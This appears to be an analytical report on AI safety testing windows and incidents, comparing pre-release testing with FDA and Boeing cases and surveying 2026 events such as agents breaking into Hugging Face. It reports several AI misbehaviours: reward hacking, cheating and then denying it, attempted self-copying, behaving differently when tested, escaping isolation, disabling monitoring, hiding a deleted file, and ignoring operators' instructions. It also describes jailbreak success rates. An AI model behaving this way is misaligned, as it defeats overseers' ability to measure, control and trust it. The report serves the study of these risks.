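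The three developers with no mention of outside testing were all followers by then, which fits the prediction. But xAI, also a follower, claimed the longest window, while Anthropic, one of the leaders, gave its outside testers less than a week. xAI didn't name its testers, so nobody can check the claim. "None mentioned" means only that the institute found no account of outside testing, so those companies may still have tested their models.

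Tests of a finished model reveal more about how safe it is than about how its developer tested it. In September 2025, CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, on R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. The model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, but the gap is too large for a slight bias to explain. DeepSeek may have tested too little to notice the weakness, or may have known about it and not thought it worth fixing.

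R1 and Llama 4 are open-weight models, so outside testing after release comes too late to fix the copies people have already downloaded. CAISI began testing DeepSeek's models after their release, and AISI did the same with GLM-5.2. But an open-weight developer can test carefully beforehand. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the methods, and OpenAI changed the training in response. The comparison suggests that a developer's priorities affect safety testing at least as much as its position relative to competitors.

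### What testers can miss in a week

Testers who have one to three weeks with a model can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run existing tests and try standard tricks, but they usually lack time to design new tests, adapt a test to the model or repeat one that failed. A longer window takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change during those weeks, so testers may end up assessing a version that nobody will use.

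Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is a rare documented case of time limiting a test. Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence either way. Anthropic published this statement and released the model. Some commentators objected. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* said a few days were "not enough time", though it expected that proper testing would have supported the release.

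More test runs make a rare fault more likely to appear, just as more users make an attack more likely. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, Apollo reported that GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself to another machine in 2% of cases when told to pursue a goal at all costs. At that rate, 35 runs have about a 50% chance of revealing the behaviour, and 150 runs have a 95% chance. A tester with five times as long to run tests would therefore be much more likely to find it.

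If a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, a thousand test runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it, and ten thousand have about a 10% chance. Ten million uses by the public would trigger it about 100 times. Extra weeks of testing before release therefore help most with faults that are neither very common nor very rare. These figures also support OpenAI's argument that real use exposes faults that tests miss. But if a very rare fault has catastrophic effects, finding it through public use would not make up for the harm.

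These figures are reliable only if a model behaves the same in a test as elsewhere, which is becoming harder to assume. When AISI showed Opus 4.6 a single conversation and asked what it was, the model recognised a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. AISI found no sabotage in its three working days of testing, but it warned that a model might wait until it was confident of not being caught. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, but did so constantly with Apollo, the other outside tester. Such results depend heavily on how a tester sets up the scene, and trying several set-ups takes time.

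More time with the same tests would not help with some problems. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the figure was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR's tests are reliable. METR also wants to know whether future models will simply learn to evade their developers' monitoring. It thinks this can't be checked with ordinary testing before release, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

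There is good evidence that short tests leave important questions open, but much less evidence on how many faults a longer test would have caught. Measuring this would require testing the same model for different lengths of time and then seeing what faults users found, which nobody seems to have done.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had started flattering them and agreeing with nearly anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

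OpenAI's account of how the fault got through is unusually detailed:

1. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check.
2. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.
3. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression.
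4. OpenAI trusted the good figures over its testers and released the update.

Running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good scores. OpenAI's testers had already noticed something wrong, and the public noticed it within a couple of days. OpenAI needed either a test for the fault or a willingness to delay the update because experienced people were uneasy. The case is therefore good evidence that a serious fault can pass a large company's safety process, but weak evidence that shorter testing causes such failures.

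It is also unclear how much harm the update did, and OpenAI gave no estimate. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny rate of bad decisions could have affected many people. OpenAI could at least restore the old version for everyone within about a day.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine offers better-designed evidence on whether time pressure leads to missed faults. Under a law passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims in return to decide on applications by set deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA's approvals began to cluster in the weeks just before these deadlines. They then checked whether new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than those approved at other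 times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3–27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2–20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5–7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a problem in two groups. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be small or very large.

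The comparison is much better than anything available for AI because it covers many products and has a control group. But the FDA didn't assign drugs to the two groups at random. Reviewers may have taken longest over the most doubtful drugs, which would then have clustered near the deadline and caused more problems no matter how carefully they were reviewed. A long review alone doesn't easily explain the result, though, because the other group included drugs that took even longer and missed their deadlines.

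FDA officials disputed the study's data and conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction to their data, so the original figures are less precise than they appear. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. This gives the original finding some support, but it isn't an independent replication because Carpenter led both studies.

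The 2012 study also suggests how the harm might arise. Reviewers had months with each drug, but records from the FDA's advisory committees indicated that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when experts weigh their doubts and decide which risks to warn people about. If this is right, the number of days spent testing an AI model may matter less than whether anyone can move the launch date when a tester finds something on the last day. Apollo's doubts about Opus 4.6 and OpenAI testers' unease about GPT-4o both came up at that late stage.

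### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2020, an investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, which led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule.

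Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. American guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing still let MCAS depend on one sensor and kept it out of the pilots' manuals. It also had a reason to play down the differences from older 737s, because it had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

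Of these cases, this one has the strongest evidence of harm, because investigators had flight recorders, internal messages and sworn testimony, and could connect the design fault to the deaths. They couldn't separate the effect of the schedule from the effects of concealment and weak supervision, which the committee also blamed. It is also a single case, and people investigated it because it ended in disaster. Other manufacturers have rushed aircraft without such results, and without being investigated in the same way.

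In December 2018, after the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. Releasing a product and learning from its use protects people only if somebody acts on what they learn. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o, but the regulator didn't act in time to prevent the second crash.

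### Which AI risks more testing would reduce

Testing before release helps most against misuse of a hosted model. Testers can look for jailbreaks, and the developer can fix them before criminals find them. In a two-week test of GPT-5's connections to other services, for example, two outside groups reported 47 findings. OpenAI considered 10 of them notable and fixed some of these before release. The developer of a hosted model can also fix a jailbreak it missed after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't, so the case for a long test is much stronger for open-weight models.

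Loss of control is harder to prevent by delaying release, because a dangerous model can do harm while it is still being trained or tested. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argues that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and that outsiders should test models during training. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model, while xAI and Z.ai claim to have finished theirs before broad internal use. Delaying GPT-5's public release to allow longer tests would have made customers safer, but OpenAI's staff would still have been using the model.

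Longer tests raise the risk of concentration of power if the company uses the model for its own research in the meantime, because each week of testing then adds a week to the internal-public gap. Four weeks hardly matter at the present rate of progress, but they would matter a great deal if AI research sped up as much as some forecasters expect. A company could avoid this by not using the model itself until the tests were complete. That would also deal with Hobbhahn's objection, but it would slow the company's research.

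Even 20 business days are too few to detect harm that builds up slowly. Testers can learn in a month that a model flatters users, but not whether a year of flattery makes those users worse at judging their own ideas. Regulators found some dangers of approved drugs only after doctors had prescribed the drugs widely, and they could find them because doctors reported side effects and somebody collected the reports. For this kind of harm, monitoring after release is more useful than longer testing before it.

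## Incidents before release and after release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test. This contradicts an assumption behind the case for longer testing, that a model under test can't hurt anyone outside the company. Other incidents began only after release, when spies, criminals or vulnerable people were using a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model that works by itself) had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public models have, to see what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended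 to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

The trouble started two months before the attack.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
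| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages, and the agents start a new message board |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into an application on the cloud platform Modal, then into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over one of its own research clusters, connects them with the Hugging Face attack and tells the public |

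The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI says the attack did not touch its own customers' data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

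People first thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's full report on the investigation (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Within hours of the first message on the new board, agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. Some then read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. The most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

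Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar probing of its systems.

This was a partial loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for weeks, but the company could stop them once it understood what they were doing. Greenblatt found that they tried hard to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people, which counts against treating the attack on Hugging Face as scheming.

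The message board may have encouraged agents to cheat, as well as pooling their discoveries. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of them cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If this holds outside experiments, a company that runs thousands of agents together can't judge how they will behave by testing them one at a time.

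OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training runs and tightened the isolation of its test environments. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to change how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from risky practices. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

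The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Some evidence supports that claim. In May, staff had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they traced the June alert to the message board. OpenAI says the people who handled the server crash in July did not know how significant the earlier events were. That explains the failure, but it also means the people who needed information about a dangerous model did not get it.

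### Other incidents behind closed doors

METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by making up results or leaving a test environment. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from internal environments. In August 2026, Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by government testers at AISI.

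On 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, and that it made the change to reflect uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the change. The new rating is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous, and better evidence that incidents had made the company less sure of its reasoning.

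The same Anthropic report disclosed that, for eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and some of the firms that supplied these workers screened them poorly. Anthropic later had a model search all 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

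In a separate case on those platforms, a few contractors used models without permission, including Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. This access was possible for several weeks, and Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody stole the weights. The damage seems to have been small, but the case shows that insiders can misuse an unreleased model, as METR had warned.

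The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December have caused no known damage either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Those attacks didn't affect systems in use, but the December findings concern cryptography that is in use. The two announcements are only four months apart, but the companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret, so the interval is weak evidence of how fast the models improved.

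This danger did not depend on a model misbehaving. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so other researchers with a strong enough model could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and will finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a concentration of power, because so few people knew of the flaws at first.

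### Harm from models in public use

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its public coding tool, for espionage. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each attack. Claude's output also included false successes, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

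Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which it could do because the attackers were using its service. Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could check, so Claude's share of the work is less certain than the fact that the attacks took place.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported an attack that used an open-weight model. Emails to government officials carried malicious software called LAMEHUG, which used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. The team gave no figure for the damage.

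A programmer could have written the same commands in advance, so the model probably added little. The software also reached the model through an online service, which could have blocked it. LAMEHUG shows that state hackers will use open-weight models, but it isn't an example of the greater fear, which is that attackers will run a very capable one privately.

The worst alleged harm came from Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and involved neither hacking nor a leading model. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida that February, alleging that months of conversation with its chatbots had made him dependent on them. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to settle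 several of the cases, before any court had decided whether its chatbots caused the deaths.

If the allegations are true, the harm came from who used the chatbots and for how long, and the existence of a better model elsewhere would have made no difference to these families. The cases most resemble slow accumulated harm, because the alleged dependence grew over months.

Less serious trouble with public models is common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 (3%) severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about agents that work as intended.

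### Do stronger models misbehave more?

If misbehaviour rose with capability, the most capable model anywhere would usually be the most likely to misbehave, which would be a reason to pay attention to the research frontier. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models of "reward hacking", which means cheating on a task to satisfy whatever measures success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the results of 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. The table also includes Gray Swan's published rates for other models, as given in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

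| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheated least. The two Anthropic models cheated at the same rate, although Fable 5.2 is clearly more capable. So cheating does not simply increase with capability, and how a developer trains its models seems to matter more. InternetUA adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, which supports concerns about developers that follow the frontier.

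Low rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested, and this weakness in the comparison is hard to remove. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to do so. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from noticing that a situation looks artificial.

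Rates also depend on the tasks and on how closely somebody checks the results. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most denied it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on a hacking benchmark and found cheating in 37.1% of the apparent successes under the basic instructions. An earlier US government audit found cheating in only 0.3% of logs, but that figure is a share of all logs, not just successes. The models in Kouremetis's study appeared to succeed in 41.5% of runs and succeeded without cheating in 26.1%, so about 15% of all runs contained a successful cheat, roughly 50 times the audit's figure.

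An average over ordinary tasks can hide the situations that matter most. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, a situation that ordinary tasks represent poorly.

Capability probably affects how much damage a cheating model can do more than it affects how often the model cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan run in which an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not mention it. A weak model can do that, but breaking into a well-defended company requires a strong one. A strong model that cheats in one run in a hundred may therefore be more dangerous than a weak one that cheats in half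 of its runs.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

The Hugging Face attack proves that a model can harm outsiders before its release, and the espionage campaign proves that spies can use a public model to do most of the work of an attack. These two incidents don't show how often such things happen, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported or how often models were used without causing harm.

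Companies decide most of what outsiders learn about internal events. The public might never have heard of OpenAI's message boards if the agents had stayed on OpenAI's servers, as they mostly did in May and June. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could study only the agents' behaviour around the Hugging Face attack, not OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything after publishing its account.

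As a result, honest companies can look worse than secretive ones. The blogger thezvi observes that Anthropic's August report disclosed much that the company didn't have to. But Anthropic removed one incident entirely. In a review of the draft that Anthropic had requested, a Claude model wrote that this incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version.

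Differences in disclosure can reverse a comparison of incident counts. Suppose outsiders learn of one in ten serious incidents inside AI companies and half of those among customers. If the record showed four incidents inside companies and ten among customers, the estimated totals would be 40 and 20.

Public models also have far more users than internal ones. If there were ten incidents among a billion public users and one among 10,000 employees, public use would cause more harm in total, but the risk per person would be 10,000 times higher inside the company. The total better shows where most harm happens now, but the risk per person, or better still per hour of an agent's work, is more useful for predicting what will happen as companies use more agents internally.

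Databases don't solve these problems. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents and hazards monitor, states in an AI-generated summary that Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of misalignment and security concerns. That contradicts Anthropic's statement to Axios that it never meant to release the model. METR proposes that companies log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst. This would do more than databases because it would supply some of the missing denominators.

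### Is release still the important barrier?

Days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn claimed that release is no longer the important barrier for harm. His reason, quoted in Axios, was that a smart, misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

The attack fits his argument closely, because the first unauthorised messages appeared during training. OpenAI provided further evidence in October when, according to Boone, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Better isolation would help, but Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, doubts that people can securely contain something much smarter than they are.

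The argument is about misaligned models, though, and most people who misuse AI need access to it first. AI companies still restrict releases to make misuse harder. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it planned to limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They were concerned that hacking skills were becoming cheaper and easier for attackers to get, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

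Asking of each incident whether it could have happened without public release gives a mixed answer.

| Incident | Type of risk | Could it have happened without public release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Loss of control (partial) | Yes |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | Misuse | Yes |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Misuse and concentration of power | Yes, though no harm is known |
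| Espionage with Claude Code | Misuse | Only if the group had stolen a model or used another one |
| LAMEHUG | Misuse | Probably, with commands written by a person |
| Deaths alleged against Character.AI | Slow accumulated harm | No, if the chatbots caused them |

Hobbhahn is therefore right about loss of control, at least in that the danger no longer starts at release. The claim fails for harm that accumulates slowly, because people have to use a system before they depend on it. Misuse falls in between, because insiders and thieves don't have to wait for a release but most other attackers do.

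## The withheld release of Claude Mythos and the open models that followed

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public to try to keep a dangerous capability from attackers. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build attacks on them by itself. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar capabilities. This is the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on withholding a model, because some defenders got the capability months before others, but there is no comparison case in which Anthropic released the model immediately.

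### From internal use to open weights

Mythos Preview looked so capable early in its training that Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before letting staff use it widely. The review was the company's first of this kind, and was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave partners access for security work only. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* puts the number of partners at roughly 50. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills, although the company's safety policy did not require it to do so.

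On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order covering Fable 5, and withdrew it on 30 June. The order did not slow Chinese developers, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 while the order was in force.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai therefore also gave some defenders a head start, though a much shorter one than Anthropic did. The release date for the weights in the table, about 28 August, is an assumption.

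| Stage | Dates (2026) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | 24 February (R) to 7 April | 42 days |
| Access for Glasswing partners | 7 April to 9 June (P) | 63 days |
| Public access, but no open-weight match | 9 June (P) to about 28 August (F) | About 80 days |
| Whole period | R to F | About 185 days |

P is the release date of Fable 5 because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. For any customers the export-control order cut off, the third stage lasted only about 59 days.

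OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 later in April also makes P less certain. GPT-5.5 was the other model that stood out in AISI's hacking tests, so the public may have had a roughly comparable model, with safeguards, within weeks of Glasswing's launch.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

F is late August only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos, and Z.ai's own results on this are mixed. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares those results with Mythos 5's.

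| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Attack tasks completed | 130 | 247 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on CyberGym, so less than one point separated the three models, and the benchmark probably no longer distinguishes the best ones. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 on the two tests of building attacks, which still show differences between the top models.

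Independent testers rank GLM-5.3 lower than its CyberGym score suggests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for the lag, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

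Irregular also found that memorised code can make tests based on known flaws less reliable. When it planted flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without much skill at finding flaws. Closed models do this too, so it may not favour GLM-5.3 over its rivals. But GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even when the testers explicitly forbade it, a small example of a model ignoring its operators' instructions.

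The two models are much closer in Anthropic's comparison. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended withholding its own model, so it had reasons to stress how dangerous the open one was. Still, Anthropic's result can be compatible with Barry's, because GLM-5.3 may nearly match Mythos Preview at one kind of attack and be further behind on an index that combines many tests.

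Late August is therefore the earliest reasonable date for F. If GLM-5.3 doesn't count as a match, the next candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Using that date would lengthen the third stage by about ten weeks.

Withholding Mythos may not have delayed GLM-5.3 much. Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise and rewarding success. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at building attacks then grew more than the company had intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. A developer that can train the skill this way doesn't need to copy a rival's outputs. Anthropic had also told every rival that such a model was possible when it announced Mythos in April.

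### Who had time to prepare

Some defenders could start preparing earlier than others. Glasswing's partners had Mythos for about 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Other defenders had Fable 5 for about 80 days, and its filters block some requests that defenders and attackers both need to make.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the related term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the research frontier and its wide availability. She argues that the cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, so stopping its spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls, and that society should instead use the buffer to make itself harder to harm. The buffer can last longer than the preparation window, which ends as soon as one capable model is available without safeguards, even if few people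 are using it yet.

Most of the partners' 143 days came from Z.ai's being behind, rather than from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Suppose Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, with safeguards, and GLM-5.3 had still come out in late August. The partners would have had the same 143 days, and all other defenders would have had 63 more than they did. Attackers who could defeat the safeguards would also have gained 63 days. On these assumptions, withholding delayed access by nine weeks for both those attackers and the defenders outside the programme.

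Anthropic also needed time to build safeguards good enough for a public release, and there is some evidence that it succeeded. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If the safeguards available in April were much weaker, an immediate release would have helped attackers more than the comparison above suggests.

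### What defenders fixed

Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, offers the clearest measure of what defenders did with early access. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives monthly counts of the security flaws the company fixed.

| Period | Firefox security fixes per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mythos Preview accounts for most of the jump in April, but not the whole rise. Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of flaws in February, and Mozilla then built a system in which AI models search the code for flaws and run tests to confirm them. The system first used Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, which found many previously unknown flaws.

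Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150. It also credits the model with roughly a third of another 111, which brings the model's total for April to about 308, or 73% of all fixes that month. The other 115 or so fixes are still more than four times the total for a typical month in 2025. Opus 4.6 might have found some of the 308 if Mozilla had kept using it, so early access to Mythos Preview probably led to fewer than 308 additional fixes.

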